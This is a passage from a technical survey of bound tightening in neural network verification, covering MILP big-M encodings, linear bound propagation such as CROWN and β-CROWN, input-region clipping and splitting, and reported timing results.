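| Large convolutional | Linear programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | Linear programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Attack images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200 | Attack images | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

All five networks were trained to be robust. For three, training minimized an upper bound on the worst loss in the box, computed by linear or semidefinite programming. The other two were trained on images altered by an attack.

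The number of unstable neurons predicts the time much better than network size does. The largest network kept 0/1 variables for only 0.65% of its ReLUs and took 46 seconds, while the 500-ReLU network kept them for 60% and took almost seven times as long. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took nearly 40 times as long. Of these two, the network trained on a linear programming bound had 3,130 neurons that were always off and 1,553 that were always on. The one trained on attack images had 875 always off and 3,383 always on, so more of its stable neurons remained in the program as linear terms.

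The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the solve time. The largest network and the 500-ReLU network have about the same number but very different times. On average, the solver explored 8 nodes of the search tree for the largest network and 4,641 for the 500-ReLU network. One difference is that the bounds eliminated about seven of the nine wrong labels for the largest network but none for the 500-ReLU network, so the solver had to rule out all nine through the search.

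Colour images give another exception. A network with 107,496 ReLUs, 1,906 of them unstable, took 15 seconds, while a network with 6,244 ReLUs, 371 of them unstable, took 22 seconds. This may be partly because the larger network misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images, which therefore needed no proof.

Network size also still affects the time needed to compute the bounds. On the 48,064-ReLU network, at most 1% of the images needed more than one node. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, those images can account for at most 12 seconds of the 46-second average. The rest must have gone mainly to computing bounds and to building and solving the first relaxation.

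Bounds can make branching unnecessary for most images. On the small convolutional network trained with a linear programming bound, the solver proved robustness or found a counterexample for more than 95% of the images without branching on any 0/1 variable. On the 500-ReLU network, a tenth of the images needed more than 17,600 nodes each.

### From intervals to linear programs to MILPs

The methods that settle the most neurons are also the slowest. Tjeng and colleagues' answer, which they call progressive bounds tightening, is to run the fast methods first and use a slower one only if its result could still change the program. The verifier goes through the network layer by layer, since the programs for one layer need the constants of the layers before it. For each neuron it proceeds as follows:

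1. Compute l and u by interval arithmetic. If u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0, stop.
2. Maximize q with a linear program over the relaxed earlier layers. If the maximum is 0 or less, the neuron is off and the verifier stops. Otherwise minimize q in the same way, and stop if the minimum is 0 or more.
3. If the neuron is still unsettled and the effort seems worthwhile, maximize and minimize q again with the 0/1 variables of the earlier layers restored, under a time limit.

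At each step, the verifier keeps the tighter of the old and new bounds. Steps 2 and 3 are forms of optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT), which solves a separate optimization problem for each bound. Tjeng and colleagues stopped after step 2 in their experiments and described step 3 as an option.

In the small network, the first layer needs no solver because the interval bounds are already exact. For q1, a single linear program proves that the neuron is off, so the verifier skips the lower bound. For q2, two linear programs give [−1, 2] and two MILPs give [−1, 1]. This takes three linear programs and two small MILPs in total, compared with sixteen programs if the verifier solved both a linear program and a MILP for each bound of all four neurons.

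The third step is useful because the second can only tighten the bounds so far. Zhao and colleagues point out that CROWN, α-CROWN and linear programs all use the same linear relaxation of each ReLU. Tuning cannot make the first two tighter than a linear program over that relaxation, so getting tighter bounds requires restoring some information about which neurons are on. In their comparison, restoring the 0/1 variables reduced the number of unsettled neurons from 269 with α-CROWN to 102.

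### Why a solver can stop early

A MILP that bounds a single neuron can take as long to solve as the verification problem itself, but a verifier can stop the solver early. While maximizing q, the solver tracks the largest q it has found at an actual input, which rises over time, and an upper limit proved by its relaxations, which falls. The upper limit at the stopping point is still a valid u, though looser than the true maximum. Tjeng and colleagues note this because Cheng and colleagues had claimed that stopping early would not give a usable bound.

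Suppose a solver maximizing q2 in the small network proves a limit of 2 from the relaxation, evaluates the input (0, 0), where q2 is −1, and then stops. Here u = 2 is a safe upper bound, but u = −1 is not, because the verifier would treat the neuron as always off and remove every input at which y is positive.

The solver can also stop once it has proved the sign of a neuron's input. Zhao and colleagues end a maximization as soon as the proved upper bound reaches zero, and a minimization as soon as the proved lower bound rises above zero. In either case the neuron is stable, even if the solver is far from finding its exact range.

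Time limits often loosen the bounds only slightly. Grimstad and Andersson bounded networks with five hidden layers of 20 neurons that approximate the pressure drop in an oil pipeline. Limiting each MILP to 60 seconds cut the average time of their most thorough procedure from 5,080 to 1,771 seconds per network and changed the bounds by only about 0.1%. But with a limit of one second per MILP on their largest test functions, the tightest bounds came from the procedure with the smallest MILPs rather than the most thorough one, because the solver made more progress on the smaller MILPs in the time available.

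### What refinement past zero is worth

Once a linear program has shown that q1 is at most −0.5, proving the true maximum of −1.5 would not improve the neuron's own encoding, because the output is 0 in both cases and the encoding no longer contains a constant for q1. The same holds for a neuron that is always on, since the equation z = q has no constants either.

A neuron that stays unstable keeps its 0/1 variable, but every reduction in its big-M constants still shrinks its triangle relaxation. In the small network with q1's neuron removed, lowering q2's upper constant from 3 to 2 reduces the relaxed maximum of y from 2.25 to 2.

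Tjeng and colleagues say that stopping at zero saves time "without affecting the strength of the problem formulation". When they ran linear programs on every neuron without interval arithmetic first, computing the bounds took 7.7 seconds per image instead of 3.4, and the search tree stayed the same size.

But a tighter bound on a stable neuron can still matter in two ways. First, suppose that interval arithmetic gives a neuron that is always on the range [0.1, 5] when its true range is [2, 3]. Interval arithmetic in the next layer starts from the wider range and produces wider bounds. Linear programs do not have this problem, because they use the equation z = q instead of the range. A neuron that is always off outputs exactly 0, so it passes on no slack.

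Second, the verifier can keep the bound as a constraint on the earlier layers. In the small network, the true bound q1 ≤ −1.5 means that h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which the relaxed first layer does not imply. Adding this constraint to the program with q2 in [−1, 2] reduces the relaxed maximum of y from 2 to about 1.33, even though q1's neuron always outputs zero. A verifier that deletes the neuron along with its bound loses this improvement. Whether the improvement justifies the extra solve depends on how loose the relaxation of the earlier layers is.

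Every method that runs later also uses the tighter bounds from earlier layers. *FOMTools* (Ranjan, Deza and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that verifies iterative optimization algorithms with the same big-M encoding, treating each iteration as a layer. When a user adds a step, the package tightens the new variables' ranges with linear programs. It then uses these ranges in interval arithmetic for later expressions, in the big-M constants and in the linear programs for the next variables. If theory limits how far an iterate can move, the package intersects that limit with the existing range.

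### Counting the solves

OBBT solves two problems per neuron, so the network with 48,064 ReLUs would take 96,128 solves for a single image. Interval arithmetic reduces this number by proving some neurons stable beforehand.

The number of solves avoided depends on how many neurons the fast method settles. In Zhao and colleagues' problems, interval arithmetic leaves 634 neurons unsettled on average, so OBBT needs up to about 1,270 solves per problem. Starting from CROWN's bounds, it would need about 600. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested adding a stage between interval arithmetic and linear programming for this reason.

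Running the solves in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation. Bounds for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a verifier can compute them all at once, but it must finish each layer before starting the next. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads, two for each solve, which is enough to run one solve for every neuron in a 256-neuron layer at once. With two solves per neuron and a limit of 30 seconds per solve, a layer takes at most a minute. Run one after another, 1,270 solves that all reached the time limit would take more than ten hours.

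### Looking back only a few layers

The MILPs also grow with depth, since the program for a neuron in the sixth layer contains all the unstable neurons of the first five. Tjeng and colleagues describe two ways to make such a program smaller while keeping the bounds valid. One is to relax the 0/1 variables. The other is to cut the network at an earlier layer, keep only the ranges of that layer's outputs, and let the outputs vary independently within them.

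The known methods differ in how many earlier layers they keep and whether they relax the 0/1 variables. Interval arithmetic uses only the bounds on the previous layer. A linear program keeps all the earlier layers but relaxes every 0/1 variable. Zhao and colleagues' rolling horizon keeps only the few layers before the neuron being bounded and does not relax their 0/1 variables.

Their method uses a chosen horizon length H. To bound the pre-activations of layer t, it builds a MILP from layer t back to layer t − H, or back to the input if fewer than H layers come before layer t. The outputs of the window's first layer may take any values within their known ranges. With H = 2 in a network with four hidden layers, the program for layer 2 starts at the input, the one for layer 3 at the outputs of layer 1, and the one for layer 4 at the outputs of layer 2. The window moves forward one layer at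 a time and uses the bounds it has just tightened. With H = 1 the method would reduce to interval arithmetic, and with H equal to the depth of the network it becomes full OBBT.

A window that starts too late can miss a dependency between its inputs. In the small network, bounding y from h1 and h2 with an exact MILP gives 3.5, the same as interval arithmetic, because the MILP lets h1 and h2 both reach 2 at once. The window has to start at x1 and x2 to find the true maximum of 1.

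Zhao and colleagues observed a similar threshold on one hard competition problem. The method settled no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers with H = 2, but almost as many as full OBBT with H = 3. Without time limits, tightening these two layers took more than four hours with either H = 3 or full OBBT, even with 24 threads per solve.

Over all 85 problems, the rolling horizon settled 654.18 neurons on average and full OBBT settled 653.86. With unlimited time, full OBBT's bounds could not be looser, because its programs contain everything in the shorter ones and more. It probably settled fewer neurons here because the solver gets further on a smaller program within the 30-second limit. The difference is tiny, so the shorter window mainly helps by reaching nearly the same bounds with less computation.

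### Neurons that settle during the search

Bounds computed before the search hold for the whole input region. Each split restricts the search to part of that region, where more neurons may be stable. If the solver fixes p1's neuron off in the small network, then h1 = 0 and h1 + h2 is at most 2. Interval arithmetic now gives q1 ≤ −1.5 and q2 ≤ 1, so q1's neuron is off in this branch and y is at most 1. With the original constants, the relaxation of the same branch allowed y to reach 1.75.

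Recomputing every bound after every split takes time. Grimstad and Andersson compute bounds once, before the search, and rely on the solver's tightening deeper in the tree. Verifiers with their own branch and bound instead update bounds as they split.

A verifier can benefit with less computation by finding in advance which neurons depend on others. One neuron depends on another if fixing the other's state forces its own. Neurons in the same layer can depend on each other this way. Since q2 = q1 + 2.5, q2's neuron is on whenever q1's is on. A verifier can detect this by applying interval arithmetic to q2 − q1, whose lower bound is positive. It can then add the inequality δ1 ≤ δ2, where δ1 and δ2 are the two neurons' 0/1 variables. The inequality removes one of the four on/off combinations from the search, but leaves the relaxed maximum of y at 2.625 because both variables equal 0.75 there.

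Dependencies can also link neurons in different layers, and combining them can prove more than one pass of interval arithmetic. Suppose q1's neuron were on. If either p1's or p2's neuron were off, interval arithmetic would give q1 ≤ −1.5, so both must be on. Then h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and again q1 ≤ −1.5. This contradicts the assumption, so q1's neuron is off for the entire region, which otherwise took a linear program to prove.

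In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a verifier named Venus. It derives dependencies between ReLUs automatically and uses them to prune the search tree of a MILP. Venus also splits the input region and uses symbolic interval propagation, which carries expressions in the inputs through the network as well as ranges. The paper reports "considerable gains" over the best tools of the time, but it is unclear from this overall result how much of the gain comes from the dependencies, because Venus combines three techniques.

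Dependencies can also guide which neuron to split. In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio split on ReLU states according to their dependencies, so that the subproblems need fewer 0/1 variables. In the small network, splitting on q2 would fix q1 in the branch where q2's neuron is off. They tested their method on all the fully connected ReLU networks from the first verification competition and report a performance gain of 145% over the best exact verifiers then available.

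Splitting the input region can make neurons stable without fixing the phase of any neuron. If the verifier cuts the square in half at x2 = 0, then in the upper half p1 lies in [−1, 2] and p2 in [−2, 1], so h1 + h2 ≤ 3, q1 ≤ −0.5, q2 ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. The lower half gives the same result with p1 and p2 exchanged. Two passes of interval arithmetic therefore prove y ≤ 2.5 without a solver. Cutting at x1 = 0 would not prove this, because in the half where x1 is positive, p1 and p2 can both still reach 2 and the interval bound on y stays at 3.5. Tjeng and colleagues suggest splitting the input for a MILP verifier as well, particularly where a split makes many neurons stable.

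A verifier can also use the property itself to prove neurons stable. It only needs to determine whether a counterexample exists, so it may add the constraint y ≥ 2.5 when it computes the bounds. With interval constants, the relaxation of the small network satisfies y ≤ 7s/8, where s = h1 + h2. A counterexample needs s to be at least about 2.86, which makes q2 at least about 1.86. That neuron is therefore on at every possible counterexample, and its output is exactly s − 1. Since s is at most 3 and ReLU(q1) is at most s/8, y is at most 2.375. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property holds without any splitting. Bounds derived this way are valid only for counterexamples to that property, so a verifier cannot reuse them for a different one.

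The effect is usually weaker in larger networks. Grimstad and Andersson narrowed the allowed output of ten randomly initialized networks, each with three hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, from [−1, 1] to exactly 0. Recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds with MILPs of the complete network made them about 24% tighter on their measure, but linear programs made them only 1.4% tighter. Forward interval arithmetic did not tighten the bounds, because it does not use the output constraint.

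## Intermediate bounds in branch-and-bound verifiers

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace the MILP solver with their own search and bound each subproblem by linear bound propagation instead of solving a linear program. The propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents α,β-CROWN's settings for MATLAB users, lists a default of 64 parallel subproblems. These tools don't use big-M constants, but they still need l and u for every unstable neuron.

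### Two lines for each ReLU

Linear bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU, z = ReLU(q) with l < 0 < u, by one line above it and one line below it:

- z ≤ u(q − l)/(u − l)
- z ≥ αq, for some α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the upper edge of the big-M triangle. The lower line is valid for every α in that range because αq is at most q when q is positive and at most 0 when q is negative. The triangle imposes both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ q, while the propagation uses a single line between the two. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) explains that using one line on each side keeps the procedure efficient, since it can then substitute a single expression for each z.

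CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is l²/2 for α = 1 and u²/2 for α = 0. α-CROWN optimizes the slopes with gradient steps. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the neuron's function (z = q or z = 0), and neither line contains l or u.

To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
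2. Replace each z by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each q by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. Maximize the resulting linear function over the input box.

If the function is a·x + c and the box has centre x̂ and radius ε, the maximum in the last step is a·x̂ + |a|·ε + c. This is the centre-and-radius rule of interval arithmetic, but the verifier applies it only at the inputs instead of at every layer, so terms from different neurons can cancel before it uses the input ranges.

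### The backward pass in the small network

Take the small network from the earlier sections, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and interval bounds on all hidden neurons. Both second-layer neurons have coefficient 1 in y, so both get their upper lines:

y ≤ (q1 + 3.5)/8 + 3(q2 + 1)/4

Substituting q1 = h1 + h2 − 3.5 and q2 = h1 + h2 − 1 turns this into y ≤ 0.875(h1 + h2). The coefficients of h1 and h2 are positive too, so the verifier uses the upper lines p1/2 + 1 and p2/2 + 1. Their sum is (p1 + p2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. The result is

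y ≤ 0.875(x1 + 2) ≤ 2.625

The LP relaxation of the big-M program also gave 2.625. Every coefficient in the backward pass was positive, so the pass used only upper lines, which are also constraints of the relaxation. The relaxation's maximum therefore cannot exceed 2.625. It reaches this value at the input (1, 0), where the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 and ReLU outputs of 0.375 and 2.25.

A backward pass combines inequalities that the relaxation already contains, so its upper bound is never below the relaxation's maximum. A linear program finds the best combination of these inequalities, while CROWN uses one fixed combination. Their bounds can differ when negative coefficients make the backward pass use the lower lines.

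### A backward pass for every neuron

The calculation above took l and u from interval arithmetic. Full CROWN computes them with backward passes too, one layer at a time. In the second layer, the bound h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 gives the upper bounds q1 ≤ x1 − 1.5 ≤ −0.5 and q2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, so the neuron for q1 is off. The upper line for q2 is at most 2 on the region, so y ≤ 2 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds without a split.

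| Hidden neurons bounded by | Output bounded by | Bound on y | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 3.5 | 0 |
| Intervals | Linear functions | 2.625 | 1 |
| Linear functions | Linear functions | 2 | 5 |

Of the five passes in the last row, four compute the lower and upper bounds of q1 and q2, and one bounds y. In a larger network, bounding the hidden neurons takes most of the computation. Suppose a network has n inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. A backward pass from layer t multiplies a list of n coefficients by t − 1 weight matrices, which takes (t − 1)n² multiplications. Computing both bounds for every hidden neuron takes about L(L − 1)n³ multiplications in total, while interval arithmetic takes 2Ln². The ratio is n(L − 1)/2, or 384 for four layers of 256 neurons. A graphics processor narrows the gap in running time because it can do the passes for a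 whole layer as one large matrix product.

Memory can become a problem sooner than time. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 neurons. Linking all of them to an earlier layer of the same size takes about 1.07 billion coefficients for the upper bounds and as many for the lower bounds, and each set occupies 4.3 gigabytes in single precision. Interval arithmetic stores only two numbers per neuron.

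α,β-CROWN has several settings that reduce this load. According to MathWorks, its default mode for convolutions, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, and the alternative, full matrices, is slower. Another setting limits how many neurons it bounds in one batch, which saves memory but not computation. For α-CROWN, auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, part of the documentation of the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, describes a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes. It saves memory on very large models and loosens the bounds slightly.

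### The work left for intervals

Interval arithmetic is too loose to supply all the hidden bounds for most networks, but it takes so little compute that a verifier can run it anyway and use it in four ways.

The first use of interval bounds is to filter neurons, as before linear programs, so that only those whose sign is still undetermined get a backward pass. With the `aux_reference_bounds` option, described in auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the library uses the supplied bounds only to determine which neurons are stable, and recomputes the bounds of the unstable ones. The documentation doesn't specify where the supplied bounds come from, but intervals are a natural source because any valid bounds will do. MathWorks lists "sparse intermediate bounds" as on by default in α,β-CROWN, but doesn't explain which neurons it skips.

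The filter's savings depend on the network. In the competition problems that Zhao and colleagues studied, about five in six neurons would still need backward passes after interval arithmetic. The savings are far greater for networks trained to keep their neurons stable.

Intervals can also replace linear bounds in layers where linear bounds would take too much memory. α,β-CROWN users can choose "ibp" or "crown-ibp" as the bounding method for a whole run. auto_LiRPA's main bounding function also accepts a list called `ibp_nodes`. The name suggests a choice for individual layers, but the documentation doesn't describe it. Neither tool's documentation mentions an automatic switch when memory runs out. In many convolutional networks the largest layers come early, where interval bounds have had few layers over which to widen. In the first layer, interval bounds are as tight as linear bounds if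 the input region is a box.

"CROWN-IBP", the mixture in the middle row of the table, uses interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds and one backward pass for each output. auto_LiRPA defines it the same way. The *API Reference* for the bounding library jax_verify describes the same split for linear programs, where interval arithmetic can supply the bounds that define the triangles. In both methods, loose intermediate bounds loosen the final result. In the small network, the mixture gives a bound of 2.625, just short of a proof. A tutorial for auto_LiRPA compares the methods on a convolutional network trained on attack images and notes that pure interval arithmetic usually gives very loose bounds there.

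Interval bounds can also tighten linear bounds, because CROWN's bounds are sometimes looser. For the lower bound of q2, the coefficients of h1 and h2 are positive, so the pass uses their lower lines. Both p1 and p2 lie in [−2, 2], where u = −l, and CROWN's rule picks slope 1. Then h1 + h2 ≥ p1 + p2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2, so q2 ≥ −3. Interval arithmetic gives −1, because it uses the fact that h1 and h2 are at least 0. An implementation that breaks the tie the other way also gets −1 here, but its bound would be looser than the interval bound on a box shifted slightly to the right.

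CROWN gives [−3, 2] for q2 and interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3]. Both are valid, so their intersection [−1, 2] is also valid, and it equals the range found with linear programs. auto_LiRPA supports such intersections through the option `reference_bounds`, which uses the tighter lower and upper bounds from the computed and supplied ones.

### What happens to the bounds after a split

When the search splits on an unstable neuron, it creates one subproblem with q ≥ 0 and one with q ≤ 0. In each, the neuron's two lines become exact. The condition on q also excludes part of the input region, but plain bound propagation does not take this into account. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) does so with one adjustable number β for each split.

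The small network shows how it works. Keep the interval constants and take the branch in which q2's neuron is off. The output is then ReLU(q1), and its upper line gives y ≤ s/8, where s = h1 + h2. With s ≤ 3, this yields 0.375. But q2 ≤ 0 also means that 1 − s is at least 0, so the verifier may add any non-negative multiple of it to the upper bound:

y ≤ s/8 + β(1 − s)

At β = 1/8 the terms in s cancel and y ≤ 0.125, the same bound the linear program gave for this branch. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β by gradient steps and stop at any time. Once a branch has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is linear there and the best β values give the exact maximum, so the search can eventually decide every case. *Beta-CROWN* reports running up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

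β improves the bound on the output. The hidden neurons' bounds are a separate matter, and the verifier has three options for them.

A branch-and-bound verifier can keep the intermediate bounds from the root, the unsplit problem, which remain valid in every subproblem. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations do this and optimize only the final layer's bounds, because hidden neurons outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. auto_LiRPA has the same default. This saves time but leaves weaker relaxations deep in the search tree, as in the small network's branch with p1's neuron off.

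Alternatively, the verifier can recompute all hidden bounds in every subproblem. Zhou and colleagues put the time at 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable. At that rate, a search with a million subproblems would take almost four months if it handled them one at a time.

The third option is to update the bounds without a new backward pass. In the same network, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem.

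### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, performs this update with little computation. At the root, the verifier computes and stores a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound on each unstable neuron as functions of the inputs. In a subproblem, it only needs to find the extreme values of these functions over the part of the input region that remains after the splits.

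A verifier can use a split to rule out part of the input box. If the branch assumes q ≤ 0, the neuron's linear lower function must also be at most 0, which is a linear constraint on the inputs. For example, suppose q2's neuron is off. With lower lines of slope 1, the stored lower function gives q2 ≥ 2·x1 − 1, so x1 is at most 0.5. The verifier can then shrink the box to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 and evaluate the stored functions again. This lowers the upper bounds on p1 and p2 from 2 to 1.5, and the upper bound on q1 from −0.5 to −1.

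Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For one constraint, a closed formula gives the new limit for each input, and the resulting box is the smallest that contains the remaining region. Further constraints can shrink the box again.

Some constraints remove part of the input region without shrinking its bounding box. If p1's neuron is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which removes half of the square. But x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1, so relaxed clipping changes nothing.

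Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's function. Suppose a deeper neuron has the stored upper bound 2·x1 + x2, whose maximum over the square is 3. With x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the verifier may subtract any non-negative multiple β of x1 + x2, which changes the maximum over the square to |2 − β| + |1 − β|. This function has kinks at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient becomes zero. At β = 1 it equals 1, the true maximum under the constraint. The method sorts the kinks and picks the best, so a single constraint needs no iterative solver. With several constraints, it adjusts one β at a time. Zhou and colleagues timed this at 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with similar accuracy.

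If the constraint cannot hold anywhere in the box, the subproblem is empty and the verifier discards it.

The linear upper bound on the output can also serve as a constraint. In the small network, y ≤ 0.875(x1 + 2) proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 6/7, so only the strip with x1 between 6/7 and 1 remains. On this strip, p1 and p2 lie in [−1/7, 2], which makes their upper lines much tighter. The backward pass then gives y ≤ 28/15, or about 1.87, even with the old interval constants for q1 and q2, and this completes the proof without a split. Pure interval arithmetic on the strip still gives 3.5, because h1 and h2 can each reach 2.

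Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three competition benchmarks in which the search splits the input box. ACAS Xu has small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, lsnc has neural network controllers, and nn4sys has networks for tasks in computer systems. The table gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time for the two kinds of clipping. Relaxed clipping here includes a refinement that clips each half of a box after the split.

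| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 | 2.56 (150 s) | 1.53 (169 s) |
| lsnc | 142.3 | 66.4 (98 s) | 5.3 (84 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.44 | 2.30 (1,166 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, and on lsnc it removes 96% of them. But on nn4sys it needed only 7% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. The extra work on each subproblem saves time only if the tighter bounds end many branches early. For networks with many unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to the neurons scored as most important for the output bound, while the others benefit from the shrunken box.

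Clipping mattered more on a harder control problem, a network that flies a quadrotor in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping, but it took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping.

The gains were moderate on larger image classifiers, where the search splits neurons. Clipping raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on a benchmark of colour photographs with 100 labels, and from 135 to 140 on tinyimagenet. Zhou and colleagues ran the verifier with and without clipping on the same hardware. They estimate that at most 168 properties could be proved on the first benchmark and 157 on the second.

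### Splitting the input box

Splitting the input region instead of the neurons, as in the cut of the square at x2 = 0, shrinks the ranges that interval arithmetic starts from. The radius of a neuron's input interval is the sum of the previous layer's radii weighted by |W|, and ReLU never widens a range, so every interval in the network is at most a fixed multiple of the box's width. If a property holds with some margin, interval arithmetic alone will prove it once the sub-boxes are small enough.

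The number of boxes limits this approach. Halving the range of each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 × 28 image. In practice, a verifier halves one input at a time and stops early in parts of the region that are easy to verify, but for images it usually splits neurons instead.

When a network is small and has few inputs, recomputing all bounds for each sub-box is practical. MathWorks lists a setting that makes α,β-CROWN branch on the inputs. The user can choose the bounding method for the sub-boxes, from pure intervals to α-CROWN. If the search has not succeeded after a set time, the tool can switch to a tighter method. The configuration that MathWorks reproduces for ACAS Xu uses plain CROWN.

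ReluVal (2018) made input splitting well known. It uses symbolic interval propagation, as Venus does, and halves the range of one input whenever the bounds are inconclusive. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes a case in which this splitting never finishes. The example network computes x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), which equals the larger of x1 and x2, for inputs in [0, 1]. The property to verify is that the output is at most 1.

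However often a verifier halves the ranges, one sub-box still contains the corner (1, 1) and points on both sides of the line x1 = x2. The neuron is unstable there, and its upper line lies above 0 at the corner, so the bound on the output stays above 1. The example is extreme because the limit equals the true maximum. Sub-boxes of width 0.2 near the corner would be enough to prove that the output is at most 1.1.

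Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts along the line x1 = x2 instead. On one side the neuron is on and the output is x2, and on the other it is off and the output is x1. Both are at most 1, so one cut completes the proof. In general, DCut cuts the region where an unstable neuron's linear bounds cross zero. It then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, and finds a box in the new coordinates using small linear programs that involve only the inputs and the cuts. It bounds the network in both coordinate systems and keeps the tightest range for each neuron, including ranges from earlier runs. If a neuron's lower and upper linear bounds differ, its state remains undecided in the strip between the two cuts, which DCut treats as a third subproblem.

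On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the problems. On one problem, it proved the property with 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the problems, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. They did not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN. Clip-and-Verify obtains similar constraints from its linear functions, but it keeps the original coordinates and avoids linear programs, giving up some precision for speed.

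### When a tighter bound gives a worse result

Tighter intermediate bounds can only help the full triangle relaxation, because the triangle shrinks as the interval narrows. With CROWN, they can make the result worse, because the rule for choosing the lower line depends on l and u.

Suppose a neuron has l = −1 and u = 3, and the verifier needs a lower bound on ReLU(q) − q, whose true minimum is 0. Since u ≥ −l, the rule sets α = 1, so the lower line is z ≥ q and the bound is exactly 0. If a better method lowers u to 0.9, the rule switches to α = 0 and the lower line becomes z ≥ 0. The verifier can then prove only that ReLU(q) − q ≥ −q ≥ −0.9, which is a worse bound even though the interval is less than half as wide.

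The rule did reduce the area of the lower line's error, from 0.5 with slope 1 to 0.405 with slope 0, but area is only a heuristic for how tight the resulting bound will be. The error for slope 1 occurs at negative q, where −q is large enough to offset it, while the error for slope 0 occurs at positive q, where it cannot.

auto_LiRPA uses this rule by default. Its documentation sets the threshold at an upper line with a slope "greater than one", which must be a slip, because the slope u/(u − l) never reaches 1 for an unstable neuron. The condition u > −l corresponds to a slope above one half. The library also offers fixed slopes of 0 or 1, which do not jump when the bounds change.

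α-CROWN removes the jump by choosing the slope for the quantity at hand. With u = 0.9 and any α between 0 and 1, the lower bound on ReLU(q) − q is −0.9(1 − α). Gradient steps increase α until it reaches 1 and the bound returns to 0. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is valid for every interval, the slope that was best before a tightening is still available afterwards. A verifier can start from it or, like auto_LiRPA by default, start from CROWN's slopes and keep the best result it finds. If it stops too early in the second case, it may still end up with a worse bound than before.

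Optimizing the slopes does not remove every difference from the linear program. Sosnin and Tsay state that a fully converged α-CROWN gives the same bounds as linear programs over the relaxed big-M encoding, but this holds only if the hidden bounds are no tighter than the relaxed earlier layers already imply. With the exact range [−1, 1] for q2 and q1's neuron off, the linear program gives y ≤ 1 because the triangle ends at q2 = 1. The backward pass extends the triangle's upper edge to q2 = 2, the largest value the earlier layers allow, and gives y ≤ (q2 + 1)/2 = s/2 ≤ 1.5. This bound uses no lower line, so there is no slope to adjust.

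A tighter bound can still do harm in a second way. Suppose another neuron has the same range and the same linear function, and a verifier raises its l from −1 to −0.5. The upper line becomes steeper, and its value at q = 2 rises from 1.5 to about 1.67. A verifier can rule out both kinds of loss by keeping the old output bound and using the tighter of the old and new ones, since improving l and u never invalidates a bound it has already proved.

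## How much tighter bounds speed up exact verification

A verifier computes its bounds before searching, so a slower bounding method saves time only if it shortens the search by more than the extra time spent on the bounds. If the bounds take B seconds and each solve takes S seconds, the total is B + S for one property, or B + kS if the same bounds serve k solves. Six research groups have timed several bounding methods on the same networks. All six used versions of the commercial solver Gurobi, so their results apply directly to MILP verifiers but only indirectly to tools with their own branch and bound.

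### What the interval stage saves

Tjeng and colleagues switched off one feature of their verifier at a time. They timed each version at ε = 0.1 on the small convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was trained to minimize a linear programming bound. The solver had up to 1,200 seconds per image. The table gives per-image averages.

| Version | Bounds | Solving | Total | Nodes | Timed out |
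|---|---|---|---|---|---|
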